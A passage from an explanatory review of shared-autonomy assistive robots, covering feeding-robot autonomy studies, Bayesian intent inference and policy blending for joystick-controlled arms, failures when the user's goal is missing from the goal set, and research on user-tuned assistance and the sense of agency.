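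In the part about autonomy, they tried the low-autonomy mode and the three modes with one automatic decision. Each of those three modes ran once correctly and once with a deliberate error, and the robot recovered from the error on its next attempt. Eight more people with impairments answered the same questions online after watching videos of an actor.

Neither group showed a statistically significant preference between the levels. The laboratory participants agreed that low autonomy took more effort than full autonomy, but automating one decision out of three did not reduce the effort. That is plausible, because a user who still has to answer two questions per bite can't look away from the screen for long.

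Their comments are more informative than the averages. One man with a very high spinal injury wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything else, but he also wanted to control its speed, since "everyone feeds themselves in life at different speeds". Another thought automatic operation was better for most things, but wanted the robot to ask him how to proceed after a failed pick-up. Neither wish matches any of the five modes, or any fixed level.

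The experiment's design limits what it shows. The researchers set up the robot so that any angle the user chose would work, but they made some of the robot's own choices fail. This gave the user's choices an advantage they might not have with a soft strawberry at home. The timing error was a five-second delay after the mouth opened, which no participant noticed. Participants would surely notice a fork that came too early, but the study didn't test this.

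The results do not show that people with greater impairments prefer more autonomy, although Nanavati and colleagues later interpreted them that way. The six participants with more severe limitations did give significantly higher scores on the questions about autonomy, but those questions covered control over the meal, effort and willingness to use the robot daily, and the gap between the groups did not depend significantly on the mode. The more severely limited participants also found the robot more useful overall. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' own interpretation, that people with more movement expect more of a robot, fits these results better.

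Finding the plate can add another decision to a meal. The robot has to locate the plate before it can pick anything up, and the plate may be out of its camera's view if the user sits sideways to the table. Karim, Nanavati and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Levels of Autonomy for Personalization in Assistive Robotics*, showed one quadriplegic man simulated videos of three approaches. The user could steer the arm until the plate was centred, steer it roughly there and let the robot finish, or let the robot scan the table by itself. The man ranked the second option highest and said he would use it 99% of the time, but he would rather find the plate himself if the robot took more than 30 seconds to take over. He had not used any of the three, and the researchers had expected the second, a form of shared autonomy, to rank highest.

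### The brain-controlled kitchen

A newer comparison, *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to favour shared autonomy more clearly. In it, 15 pairs of healthy adults operated two robots in a simulated kitchen, and each person had ten minutes to get an assigned food and drink to the table. They used an eye tracker, a cap that recorded electrical signals from the brain, and a jaw sensor that let them correct a wrong selection by clenching their teeth.

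With assisted teleoperation, participants drove the robot by looking at zones on the screen, looked at an object to select it, and chose an action by imagining a movement. With shared autonomy, they looked at a place in the kitchen and the robot drove there by itself, but they still selected objects and chose actions in the same way. With full automation, they used the brain signal to choose a food and a drink from a series of pictures, and the robot did everything else.

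Of 15 pairs, two succeeded with assisted teleoperation, 12 (80%) with shared autonomy and 10 (66.7%) with full automation. Setionago (2026), in *Brain-controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload with users*, reported the gap between shared autonomy and full automation without mentioning that it was not statistically significant. The same pairs used every mode, and the published test result implies that three succeeded with shared autonomy but not full automation, while one did the opposite. If the two modes were equally effective, those four pairs would split at least that unevenly more than 60% of the time, as four coin tosses do.

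The modes also differed in how people chose their food. Full automation relied on the brain signal, which the software classified correctly in only 59% of tests, where guessing would give 50%. Shared autonomy used the much more reliable eye tracker. Douglas and colleagues point out that the gap might have changed if people had chosen their food by eye in both modes, and they warn against drawing general conclusions about shared autonomy from the result.

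A trial failed if a robot delivered the wrong item or ran out of time. No trial with full automation ran out of time, so all five failures must have been wrong deliveries. The robots' arms completed 84% of their attempted movements in this mode, a higher share than in the others, but some robots carried the wrong food or drink to the table. A user who can say what she wants only once depends heavily on the robot interpreting that request correctly.

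Full automation still had large advantages. It took 151 seconds on average, compared with 425 for shared autonomy, and the time users spent giving commands fell from 143 seconds to 17. Participants generally preferred it, especially for routine tasks, though they wanted more feedback and a way to step in. But it offered only two foods and two drinks and followed a preset sequence of actions, so some of its convenience came from giving users few choices.

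Douglas and colleagues suggest that people with severe impairments might put more weight on keeping control than healthy volunteers do. That could be true of some, but a designer should not assume it, because the man who wanted to give his feeding robot a single command was one of the most severely paralysed people in that study.

### What small studies can show

The feeding study found no clear preference among ten people, but it could have missed a preference that most disabled users share, and it does not show that the modes are equally good. If eight out of ten people prefer the same one of two modes, a standard two-sided test does not count the result as significant, because ten tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. At least nine would have to agree.

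Small studies can detect large effects, such as the failure of assisted teleoperation in the simulated kitchen. They can also show that a problem or preference exists. One man's wish to set the speed of his fork shows that a robot without a speed control will frustrate at least one person, but not how many others share his preference.

Laboratory studies also miss much of what happens at a meal. Nanavati and colleagues found few assistive robots that researchers had left with users to operate freely in everyday settings, and several papers gave those trials only a short section. Some of the researchers behind the feeding study have since tested their robot outside the lab. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-Assisted Feeding System for Out-of-Lab Use* (2025), five people with motor impairments and a disabled member of the research team used it to eat meals of their choice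 in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. A disabled researcher then ate ten meals with it at home over five days. Unexpected problems kept arising, but users could get past many of them because the system let them take over steps that the robot normally did. This is a practical reason to keep the steps separate even when the automation usually works.

Ten meals eaten by one man cannot show what disabled people in general prefer, but they could show what he prefers if he used the modes in random order over enough meals and recorded how each meal went. Nanavati and colleagues recommend such methods, which statisticians developed for trials with a single participant. The methods work well for assistive robots because the robot on his wheelchair has to divide the work in a way that suits him, whatever the average user would choose.

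## Inferring what the person wants and combining the commands

Users of the feeding robots in the previous section chose a piece of fruit by naming it or picking it on a screen. The woman steering an arm with her joystick hasn't specified a target, so to help her, the arm's software has to infer what she is reaching for from her joystick movements and combine its own command with hers. It has to do this many times a second, while she may be changing her mind.

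Engineers call guessing what the person wants "intent inference" and combining the commands "arbitration". Most systems guess using a goal set, which is a list of things the person might want. Much of the risk to the person's freedom of choice comes from goals missing from that list.

### From pushes to beliefs

The software stores a probability for each goal, usually called its belief in that goal. Each time the joystick sends a signal, it updates the beliefs by Bayes' rule:

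new belief in a goal ∝ P(input | goal) × old belief in the goal

Here P(input | goal) is the probability that the person would give this input if she wanted that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the software then scales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the cup is straight ahead of the gripper, the tissues are to the left, and the software starts with a belief of 0.5 in each. The woman pushes forward. The software's model of her gives that push a probability of 0.6 if she wants the cup and 0.2 if she wants the tissues. Multiplying these by the starting beliefs gives 0.3 and 0.1, which become 0.75 and 0.25 when scaled to sum to 1. If she pushes forward again, the products are 0.45 and 0.05, and belief in the cup rises to 0.9.

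Each push tripled the odds that her goal was the cup. Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters, so 0.06 and 0.02 would have produced the same beliefs, even though her pushes would then have been unlikely under either goal.

Calculating the probabilities requires an assumption about how people steer. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, assume that people take roughly efficient routes, so a route becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. For each goal, their software adds the cost of the route so far to the lowest cost of finishing it, and compares the total with the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the start. For example, if cost is measured as distance and the woman has moved the gripper 20 centimetres, finishing at the cup would take another 12, for a total of 32, against 30 by the direct route. Finishing at the tissues would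 take another 25, for a total of 45, against 35 by the direct route. The detour would be 2 centimetres for the cup and 10 for the tissues, so the cup is more likely.

Dragan and Srinivasa compared a method that uses the hand's whole route with a simpler one that picks whichever object is nearest the hand. Eight students controlled a robot arm through body movements tracked by a camera, and always had to grasp the farther of two objects. The method that used the whole route identified the right object for a significantly larger share of the movement. Always using the farther object put the simpler method at a disadvantage, but they estimate that it would have done worse anyway.

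The assumption that people take efficient routes suits some users better than others. Some of the students moved one joint at a time. A joystick user who has to switch modes may similarly go forward first and then sideways, and the software could mistake the first half of that route for a direct path to something else. Tremor is another problem, which *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, 2022) handles by modelling the command the user intends separately from what her hand does to the interface. If her hand often slips, each push should count for less. With probabilities of 0.45 and 0.3, for example, two forward pushes bring belief in the cup only to 0.69.

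### From beliefs to movement

The software then combines the commands in the weighted sum introduced earlier, u = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_robot, but the robot's share, alpha, now rises with its confidence. A simple rule is α = (belief − 0.6) / 0.4, with alpha at zero whenever the belief is below 0.6. In the example this gives:

| | Belief in the cup | Belief in the tissues | Robot's share (alpha) |
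|---|---|---|---|
| Before she pushes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After one push | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| After two pushes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

If she does want the cup, she will hardly notice the change. Both commands point the same way, and the robot corrects the small errors in hers.

This approach is called policy blending. Dragan and Srinivasa showed that it covers many older kinds of help, such as virtual guide rails, forces that push the arm away from obstacles, and robots that take over close to the object. These differ mainly in the rule for alpha. *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy* (2019) mentions another possible rule, which bases alpha on how far apart the two commands are. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) that alpha should also depend on the particular user.

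Their 2012 experiment compared two rules for sharing control. A "timid" robot increased its share of control as it became more confident but never took over completely, while an "aggressive" one took over once its confidence passed a threshold. The experiment also varied whether the task was easy or hard and whether the robot's guess was right or wrong.

Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, but they took 30 seconds longer when the robot guessed wrong than when it guessed right. The timid robot was faster overall, but only because the researchers had made the robot guess wrong half the time. They estimate that the aggressive robot would be faster if it guessed wrong less than 16% of the time. When the guess was right on hard tasks, every participant finished sooner with the aggressive robot.

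When the task was easy and the robot guessed correctly, opinions were split. Some participants preferred the timid robot even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's movements without realising that they were no longer in control. The 16% figure is rough because it comes from eight students, and a wrong guess might delay someone with a slow interface by much more than 30 seconds.

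### When the letter is not on the list

Now suppose the woman wants the letter, which is on the far side of the table, to the right of the cup. The designer put only the cup and the tissues in the goal set. She pushes forward twice to get closer to the letter. The beliefs must add up to one, so the software cannot record that she wants neither object. Her pushes fit the cup better than the tissues, so belief in the cup rises to 0.9, as before.

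Then she pushes right. The model gives that push a probability of 0.1 whether she wants the cup or the tissues. Multiplying both beliefs by 0.1 and rescaling them to sum to 1 leaves the cup at 0.9 and alpha at 0.75. If her command is 10 centimetres per second to the right and the robot's is 10 straight ahead, the hand moves right at 2.5 and forward at 7.5, about 72 degrees away from the direction she commanded. Pushing right again does not change the beliefs.

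Her letter is now harder to reach than it would be with no help, even though nobody decided that she should not read it and a quarter of the command is still hers.

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, created this situation on purpose. Eighteen people from a university campus, with an average age of 25, used a joystick to make a seven-joint arm pick up an object behind and between two others. In one condition, the researchers gave the software only the two front objects as possible goals. People did significantly better when they steered the arm unaided. On a seven-point scale, frustration averaged 5.3 with this form of help and 1.6 without it, and nobody preferred it. One participant thought the task was impossible because the robot was "stuck in an infinite loop", alternating between the two wrong objects.

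Belsare and colleagues designed the task to be easy to do by hand and hard for software with an incomplete list. The task shows how badly such software can fail, but gives little evidence of how often it would fail in a home kitchen.

### Giving control back when no goal fits

One remedy is to fill in the list while the robot works. Belsare and colleagues also tested a system that does this with a camera on the arm's wrist. One program counts the objects in view, another groups the camera's depth measurements into that many clusters, and the centre of each cluster becomes a goal. In the difficult task, this system required significantly less time and effort than the incomplete list, and average frustration fell to 2.1.

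The camera might miss the letter, because the software removes the points that belong to the table before looking for objects, and a sheet of paper lying flat might be removed with them. She may also want to do something other than grasp an object, such as hold the arm still while a neighbour gets past. Three of the 18 participants in the study preferred unaided steering in all three tasks, even in the one where another version of the help had the exact location of every object.

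Another option is to add "none of these" to the goal set. Suppose the software starts with probabilities of 0.4 for the cup, 0.4 for the tissues and 0.2 for "none of these". Someone who wants an unlisted object might push in any of four directions, so each direction gets a probability of 0.25 under "none of these". After two forward pushes, the probability of the cup is 0.83 and alpha is 0.59. If the woman then pushes right, that push is two and a half times as likely under "none of these" as under either listed goal, so alpha falls to 0.38. A second push to the right takes alpha to about 0.01, and she is steering again.

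The extra hypothesis reduces the robot's help when she does want the cup. After two pushes, the robot's share is 0.59 instead of 0.75. A person with a tremor, who most needs the help, may lose more of it because her pushes fit every goal poorly. Modelling her tremor separately, as Gopinath does, should reduce that problem. When the user wants the letter, the extra hypothesis only stops the robot from pulling her away from it and doesn't help her get it.

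The software can also lower its confidence directly when the inputs fit no goal. If she wanted the cup, most of her pushes should have a probability of 0.6 under the model. A single push with a probability of 0.1 means little, but a run of them suggests that the model is wrong, and the software can then reduce alpha even though belief in the cup is still 0.9.

Belsare and colleagues use a confidence score that does not have to add up to one across the goals:

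confidence = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × e^(−distance)

Agreement measures how well her push points towards the object. For a full push, it is 1 directly towards the object, 0 at right angles and −1 directly away from it. The second term approaches 0.7 as the gripper gets close. If the gripper is almost touching the wrong object and she pushes sideways, confidence in that object is still about 0.7, and even pushing directly away only lowers it to 0.4. In the difficult task, where the wrong objects stood right beside the correct one, the robot always had high confidence in a wrong one. The researchers chose the weights after a small pilot study, and a designer who cared more about avoiding wrong guesses could give agreement a larger weight.

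Finally, the designer can guarantee the user a minimum share of the command. Belsare and colleagues capped alpha at 0.8, and they say participants could regain control from the confused robot only because of this cap. But with only a fifth of the command, a user who pulls straight back at 10 centimetres per second while the robot pushes forward at 10 will still see the hand move forward at 6. At equal speeds, the user needs more than half the command to reverse the hand.

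Dragan and Srinivasa prove that a blend cannot hold the arm in one place whatever the user does, except in contrived cases such as software that exactly cancels every possible push. The user can therefore move the hand somewhere, but may not be able to move it to the letter. A minimum share works best when the user's resistance also lowers the robot's confidence. This seems to have happened in their study, where participants quickly pushed back when the robot headed for the wrong object, which lowered its confidence.

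### Helping before the goal is clear

In the table example, blending gives no help until belief in one goal passes 0.6. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes an earlier approach that treats the goal as hidden and chooses the movement with the best average result across all the goals, weighted by belief. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. Solving it exactly is usually impractical, so the software may use an approximation called hindsight optimisation, planning as if it will learn the true goal right after the next step.

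Suppose the cup and the tissues are equally far away, each about 37 degrees to one side of straight ahead. Moving one centimetre forward brings the gripper about 0.8 centimetres closer to both. Moving one centimetre towards the cup brings the gripper one centimetre closer to the cup but less than 0.3 centimetres closer to the tissues, which averages about 0.64 centimetres when each has a belief of 0.5. So the robot moves forward, then turns towards the cup as evidence for the cup builds up. Robots that act this way have reached users' goals faster and with less input than robots that predict first and then act.

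Earlier help has a drawback when the list is incomplete. If the letter is off to the right, this robot immediately starts pulling the woman's hand forward, while a blending robot would still let her steer.

A robot can also try to get clearer signals. When the cup and the tissues are side by side, a forward push fits both equally well, so the robot can learn more from a sideways push. Gopinath developed software that works out which joystick mode would make the user's next push most informative and switches to it. In one study, it did this at the user's request. This could spare her a long wait while the robot guesses. However, switching modes also changes which movements she can make next, and the software chooses the mode to distinguish between goals already on its list. A mode that helps it tell whether she wants the cup or the tissues may be the wrong one for reaching the letter.

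### Staying close to what the person commanded

Reddy and colleagues' own method doesn't need a set of possible goals. Their software learns by trial and error to estimate how well each possible movement is likely to turn out, given the scene and the user's input. It then discards every movement whose estimate falls below a threshold and makes the remaining movement closest to the user's command. The method becomes teleoperation if the threshold is very loose, while the robot decides everything if the threshold is so tight that only the best movement remains.

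This could make a large difference at the table, because if a push to the right is above the threshold, the arm moves right with no pull towards the cup. The method also helps people steer well, because they correct their steering by watching its effect. Reddy and colleagues warn that a robot that keeps ignoring a person's input can make that input worse.

Twelve people used the method to play Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, and they succeeded substantially more often and crashed less with it. Four others used it to fly a small drone in a pilot study. Neither task involved a robot arm, and Reddy and colleagues call the work a proof of concept.

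Even without a goal set, the software can miss goals that were absent from its training. It learns from rewards, including a signal from the user when she succeeds. If she never reached for a letter during training, the software may assign a low value to a push towards the letter and discard that push. Farhadi and colleagues note that learned methods generally have difficulty with intentions outside their training data.

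The same problem affects newer methods based on diffusion models, which many image generators also use. The software adds random noise to the user's command, then a model trained on good examples of the task removes the noise. This pulls the command towards movements like those in the examples. Adding more noise strengthens the pull, which may prevent the user from making a movement unlike any of the examples.

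A system can also leave some joints entirely to the user. *Towards Wearable Interfaces for Robotic Caregiving* (Padmanabha, Majidi and Erickson, 2025) describes a system that takes a description of the target in words, finds the object with a vision model, and lines up the gripper by controlling only certain joints. Henry Evans, a non-speaking man with quadriplegia, tried it at home during a seven-day study while steering a mobile manipulator with head movements. It cut the time he needed to fetch a drinks can by 70%. A user could describe the target as a "letter", so nobody would have to think of that object in advance. But this evidence comes from one user, and Belsare and colleagues point out that many disabled people cannot use language as an interface.

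### When she lets go of the joystick

In a blend, letting go of the joystick counts as a command of zero speed. If alpha is 0.75 and the robot's command is 10 centimetres per second towards the cup, the arm keeps moving at 7.5 centimetres per second. Belsare and colleagues intended something like this, since their users could pass control to the robot by giving no input. In teleoperation, letting go stops the arm. A designer can keep that rule in shared autonomy by scaling the robot's command to how hard the user is pushing the joystick.

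For someone whose hand tires quickly, an arm that keeps moving after she lets go of the joystick may be the best thing about the system. But she may also let go because her hand slipped, because she stopped to answer a question, or because she just noticed that the arm is reaching for somebody else's cup. The joystick sends the same zero each time. A robot that treats that zero as permission to continue is close to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine goes ahead unless the person objects in time.

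The designer also has to decide how a pause should affect the beliefs. Gopinath compared three inference methods in a scene with two goals. With a method that uses the route so far, a pause changed the beliefs very little, so the robot's share would stay high. Another method went back to treating both goals as equally likely, which would return alpha to zero under the rule used here.

The third method was a Bayesian update that allows for the person changing her mind. It includes a probability of switching from each goal to every other goal, and during a pause the beliefs drift towards the long-run balance those probabilities imply. If the woman has a 10% chance of switching between the cup and the tissues at each step, belief in the cup falls from 0.9 to 0.82, then to 0.76, and after seven steps it is below 0.6. As the belief falls, the arm slows down and stops.

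However, the long-run balance doesn't have to be even. If the software has learned that she wants the cup 80% of the time, its belief settles at 0.8 and alpha at 0.5. The arm then heads for the cup at half speed even when nobody is touching the joystick.

### Acting on cues instead of commands

Some robots take no deliberate commands while they work, but adjust what they do in response to the user's natural behaviour. Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) call this implicit control in *Control Without Control*. Padmanabha and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar idea, "passive control", modelled on human carers, who notice when someone has finished chewing without being told.

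Gupta and colleagues analysed comments from people who had used one of two robot feeding systems. Users of the first, WAFFLE, wear glasses with a motion sensor and a contact microphone, which pick up chewing, talking and head movements. The robot waits while the user is busy and brings the next bite when the user seems ready. Fifteen people without motor impairments and two with them compared WAFFLE with two other robots, one that responded when they opened their mouths and one that worked on a fixed timer. The second system, CRAFTT, uses a camera to look for signs of discomfort in the user's face, head and eyes, and adjusts how fast the food approaches and how far away it stops. Twenty-six people without impairments compared CRAFTT with a robot that did not adapt.

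Many participants felt in control even though they had given no commands. Of the comments on whether the robot responded to them intuitively, 11 of 15 about WAFFLE and 13 of 15 about CRAFTT described this feeling. One participant with an impairment said of WAFFLE, "I'm in control of the meal". Participants found WAFFLE about as undemanding as the timer but ranked it higher for preserving their sense of control. Others preferred to open their mouths because that gave them a definite way to tell the robot what to do. One complained that delaying WAFFLE meant "coming up with something" to influence it. WAFFLE sometimes failed to detect that people were still chewing, and some felt they had to sit unnaturally still.

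These comments are evidence of how users felt. Gupta and colleagues define the sense of control as the user's perception that her behaviour meaningfully influences the robot, and they suggest that a rough intuition of how the robot responds may be enough to produce this sense. It can be mistaken. One CRAFTT user said, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions", but the system adjusts speed and distance, and nobody tested whether a frightened face would stop the fork. The study also counts only comments that mentioned each theme, a single researcher coded the comments on each system, and some of the authors had worked on the systems. Only two of the 43 participants had motor impairments.

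Implicit control suits the timing of bites quite well, because people already time their bites without thinking about it. It works less well when a person's natural behaviour doesn't show what she wants. Someone who has finished chewing may be ready for another bite, or she may have had enough. Gupta and colleagues recommend implicit control only where the link between the cue and the robot's action is reliable and easy to understand, and they say designers can combine it with explicit controls, including a safety override. A user who doesn't want the next spoonful needs at least one signal she can give on purpose.

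## Letting the person set the amount of help

In the example at the table, the robot started to help when its belief in a goal passed 0.6, and its share of the command, alpha, could rise to 1. A designer picked those numbers. Alpha changed as the woman pushed the joystick, but the rule that set it was the same for every user and task, whether she was having a good day or a bad one.

The software can change the rule during use, for example by giving more help when the user seems to be struggling, or the user can change it herself.

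### Who chooses the rule

With a fixed rule for how much the robot helps, engineers know what they are testing and users can get used to it, but it is hard to find one that suits everybody. Jain and Argall (2016), in *An Approach for Online User Customization of Shared Autonomy*, cite earlier studies that contradict each other. In one, users wanted the robot to take over complex movements completely, while in another they preferred to control the arm themselves when grasping things. Gopinath adds that one person's needs also change, because disease can weaken her hands and rehabilitation can strengthen them.

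Software that adjusts the help needs some sign that the user wants more or less of it. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tried using emotions as that sign. Thirty people used two handles to steer two robot arms through fiddly tasks, such as putting test tubes in a rack. Ten got no help, ten got help based on the geometry of the task, and ten got help based on how they seemed to feel. For the last group, software estimated their feelings from their face, heart signals and arm movements. If for a full second it classified someone as likely to be frustrated, stressed, tired or sad, the robot took over one arm and made a planned movement. Seeming to cheer up was not enough for the person to get the arm back.

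The group with emotion-based help rated their overall control at 7.4 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for geometry-based help and 5.8 for no help. Each group had ten different people and there were no significance tests, so these differences may be due to chance. The emotion estimates matched the participants' own descriptions only 25.9% of the time. Participants described themselves as focused for most of the task, so a program that always answered "focused" would probably have done better. Some people looked tense when they were concentrating well, and others smiled when they were confused.

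Gopinath argues that users should adjust the amount of help themselves, as they do with the air conditioning in a car. To set the temperature automatically, a car would need information about the passenger's clothing and mood, so it is simpler to let her turn it down. The comparison works as long as the user can make the adjustment quickly and tell right away whether it helped, which is harder to arrange with a robot arm than with air conditioning.

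### Tuning the rule by voice

In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let 17 people, four with spinal cord injuries and 13 uninjured, tune how much a robot arm helped them. The rule for helping had three adjustable numbers: the confidence at which help began, the confidence at which it stopped rising, and the maximum level of help (alpha). Participants only had to say "more", "less", "little more" or "little less", and a researcher changed the numbers, usually in steps of 0.1.

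A single word is a crude way to change three numbers. Suppose help begins at a confidence of 0.4 and reaches its ceiling of 0.7 at a confidence of 0.8. Under the paper's mapping, "less" lowers the ceiling to 0.6 and moves the two confidence values to 0.3 and 0.9. At a confidence of 0.8, the amount of help, alpha, falls from 0.7 to 0.5, as the user would expect. But at 0.4 it rises from 0 to 0.1, so someone who said "less" because the arm interfered too early would find that it starts even earlier.

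Before tuning, everyone tried the task without help and with three preset levels. They then adjusted the help and tried again until they were satisfied, which took ten minutes on average. Each person did this for two tasks, grasping and scooping, making 34 rounds of tuning in all.

All 17 participants found a setting they were happy with, though it was not always the most efficient one. In 7 of the 34 rounds, people were at least one standard error slower with their own setting than with the maximum preset, and in 14 they switched modes more often. Gopinath and colleagues infer that people wanted something besides speed and low effort, since they had already tried the maximum.

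The seven slower rounds are weak evidence for this because people did only three timed trials with each setting. If the two settings had been equally fast, the personal one would still have been that much slower by chance in roughly five to eight rounds out of 34.

The change between the first task and the second is better evidence. People started the second task with the setting they had chosen for the first and could adjust it again. On average, the uninjured participants turned the help down and then did worse, while the injured participants turned it up and did better. Both changes in the amount of help were statistically significant, although there were only four injured participants. People who could manage the arm fairly well seem to have given up some performance to steer more themselves, while people who found it harder did not.

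With their own settings, the injured participants were no longer significantly slower than the uninjured ones. Gopinath and colleagues call the two groups statistically equivalent, but a comparison with four people in one group could easily miss a real difference. The gap may also have narrowed partly because the uninjured participants chose to go slower.

### A dial for alpha

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, gave 24 people direct control of alpha. The participants came from a general population, and more than half were aged 18 to 24. They used a joystick to steer a seven-joint arm to an object. The gripper did not have to turn, so the joystick's three signals could control the arm without switching modes. The software was also given the goal object, so it could not guess wrong. Alpha affected only the direction of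 movement. The joystick controlled the speed, and the arm stopped when the person let go.

In the first part of the study, participants reached for a small can in five pairs of trials, without a dial and without knowing the value of alpha. After each pair, they said which trial had given more help. Most could tell when the values differed by 0.2 or more, but not when they differed by 0.1. They also rated four statements about the second trial in each pair, including one that the arm had moved "as if it was obeying my will".

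People reported a weaker sense of agency on all four statements as alpha rose. Longer, less efficient paths went with a stronger sense of agency (a correlation of 0.52), but alpha could produce this correlation even if path length had no effect on how people felt. The robot always headed straight for the can, so a higher alpha shortened the path, and it also lowered the agency ratings. On some trials with a high alpha, however, the path was nearly as short as possible and the person still rated their sense of agency above neutral.

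In the second part, participants could turn a dial to set alpha anywhere from 0 to 1, before or during the task, and a screen showed its value. They grasped a water bottle, which was easy, and a golf ball on a tee, which was harder. The researchers told them that speed did not matter. Over 192 trials, the results were:

| What happened to alpha | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Averaged at or near 0.5 | 53.6% |
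| Averaged around 1 | 20.3% |
| Stayed at 0 | 4.7% |
| Did not change during the trial | 66.7% |
| Changed during the trial by enough to notice | 15.6% |

The last two rows overlap with the first three. When people did change alpha during a trial, they nearly always changed it only once.

### The pull of the starting value

People may have chosen settings near the middle because the dial started at 0.5 on every trial, rather than because they like to share control equally. Collier and colleagues chose that value to avoid pushing people towards either extreme, but they acknowledge that it may have pushed them towards the middle. Anyone who preferred 0.8 had to move the dial there eight times, whereas anyone who preferred 0.5 could leave it alone. Starting the dial at 0.2 for half the trials and 0.8 for the rest would be a simple way to separate preference from inertia. If people moved it to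 about the same place from both starting points, that would be good evidence that they preferred that setting.

Adjusting the dial also took effort. Collier and colleagues suspect that many participants left it alone because they were busy steering. Those participants had two working hands, whereas the woman at the table might have to let go of her joystick, find the dial, turn it, and find the joystick again, all to make one reach slightly easier. If she never touches the dial, the designer should not assume she is content with the setting.

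Asking people how much help they want spares them the effort of adjusting it, but has its own problems. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, Goldau, Pascher and colleagues asked 24 wheelchair users, nearly all with limited arm and hand function, to rate how much automation they would like. At a trade fair, the participants had just tried a robot arm that suggested directions of movement and let them decide whether to follow. The most common answer was the midpoint between manual control and full automation, and nobody chose the highest levels. Participants said they needed some automation but wanted to stay independent of technical devices.

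The midpoint is also an easy answer for someone who isn't sure, and the only robot respondents had tried that day was a compromise between the two extremes. Their rejection of the highest levels is more informative, especially since people using the dial chose an alpha near 1 in a fifth of trials. But the two questions were different, since a person can be happy for a robot to finish one reach for a bottle without wanting a robot that does everything.

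### How researchers measure the sense of agency

Collier and colleagues measured the sense of agency with a questionnaire, which captures people's judgement in hindsight. Things besides how much control they had can affect that judgement. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, had people steer a dot to a square that kept changing colour. The trial counted as a success if the square happened to be white when the dot arrived, and as a failure if it was blue. Steering was almost identical in both cases, but after a success people said they had been more in control. A user who has just spilled her tea may similarly give the arm a low rating, even if it followed her joystick perfectly.

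A less direct method uses intentional binding. When people cause an event, they tend to judge the delay between their action and the event to be shorter than it was. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a flight simulator experiment in which participants had to steer an aircraft away from a collision. They chose a new heading, entered it with a wheel and pressed a button to confirm it, then estimated how long a success message took to appear. As the researchers automated more of these steps, the estimates got longer, which suggests that people felt less as though they had caused the result. The method is hard to use with a joystick because continuous steering has no single moment of action to time.

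Neither method lets a robot measure how its user feels while she is using it. Collier and colleagues propose a substitute based on the comparator model, a theory from cognitive science. According to this theory, people predict what their action will do and compare the prediction with what happens, and a noticeable mismatch weakens their sense of agency. A robot can't observe the prediction, but it has data on the user's commands and the arm's movements, so they propose measuring the angle between the direction the user commanded and the direction the arm moved.

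This angle was about 72 degrees when the woman reached for the unlisted letter with an alpha of 0.75, and it would have been about 23 degrees with an alpha of 0.3. In the study, larger average angles went with lower ratings, so a robot might monitor the angle and reduce its share when the angle gets too large.

But a small angle does not show that the user has control. If alpha is 1 and she happens to push towards the cup while the robot is heading there, the angle is zero, although the arm would have gone to the cup whatever she did. A large angle can also be harmless. If a tremor jerks her hand to the left and the robot keeps the arm going forward, the arm has not followed her command but has done what she meant. Collier and colleagues suggest that the angle measures only the immediate feeling of agency, but they tested it only against the questionnaire, which measures a considered judgement.

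### When help makes people feel more in control

In several experiments, more automation made people feel more in control. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), people steered a dot into a square by pressing two keys. They did better and reported a stronger sense of agency when the computer ignored their mistaken key presses, even though this meant discarding many of their commands.

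Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied the amount of help in steps. Sixty people used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably across a screen. Without telling them, the computer reduced the distance between the cursor and the centre by a fixed percentage. This amounts to the same weighted sum that a robot arm can use:

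cursor = (1 − α) · where the person steered it + α · centre of the bar

With an alpha of 0.33, people felt more in control than they did with no help. At 0.66 their ratings did not differ significantly from those with no help, and at 1 they were lower. Across two experiments, Ueda and colleagues found that the sense of agency began to decline only when automation exceeded 90%.

Participants in these two experiments might have taken credit for the improvement because they did not know about the help. That is probably not the whole explanation, since Collier and colleagues cite an experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) in which people took credit for better performance even when they knew about the help.

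The tasks also differed in other ways. At any moment there is only one right place for the cursor, so the person and the computer steer it towards nearly the same place. With the arm, a person might move forward and then down, while the robot pulls diagonally towards the can the whole time. The bar was also hard to follow, so help could improve performance a lot, whereas most of Collier and colleagues' participants could probably have reached the can alone. Asking people to compare the amount of help in two trials also draws attention to the robot's part in them. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it's unclear which matters most.

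The difficulty of the task may be especially important for disabled users. A reach that is easy for a student can be hard for a woman with a tremor. If help makes the arm go where she meant it to, she may feel more in control with help than without it. The injured participants in Gopinath and colleagues' study turned the help up, which fits this idea but does not test it. Collier and colleagues warn that their results do not transfer directly to disabled people, whose sense of agency may work differently.

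### Whether felt control is the right target

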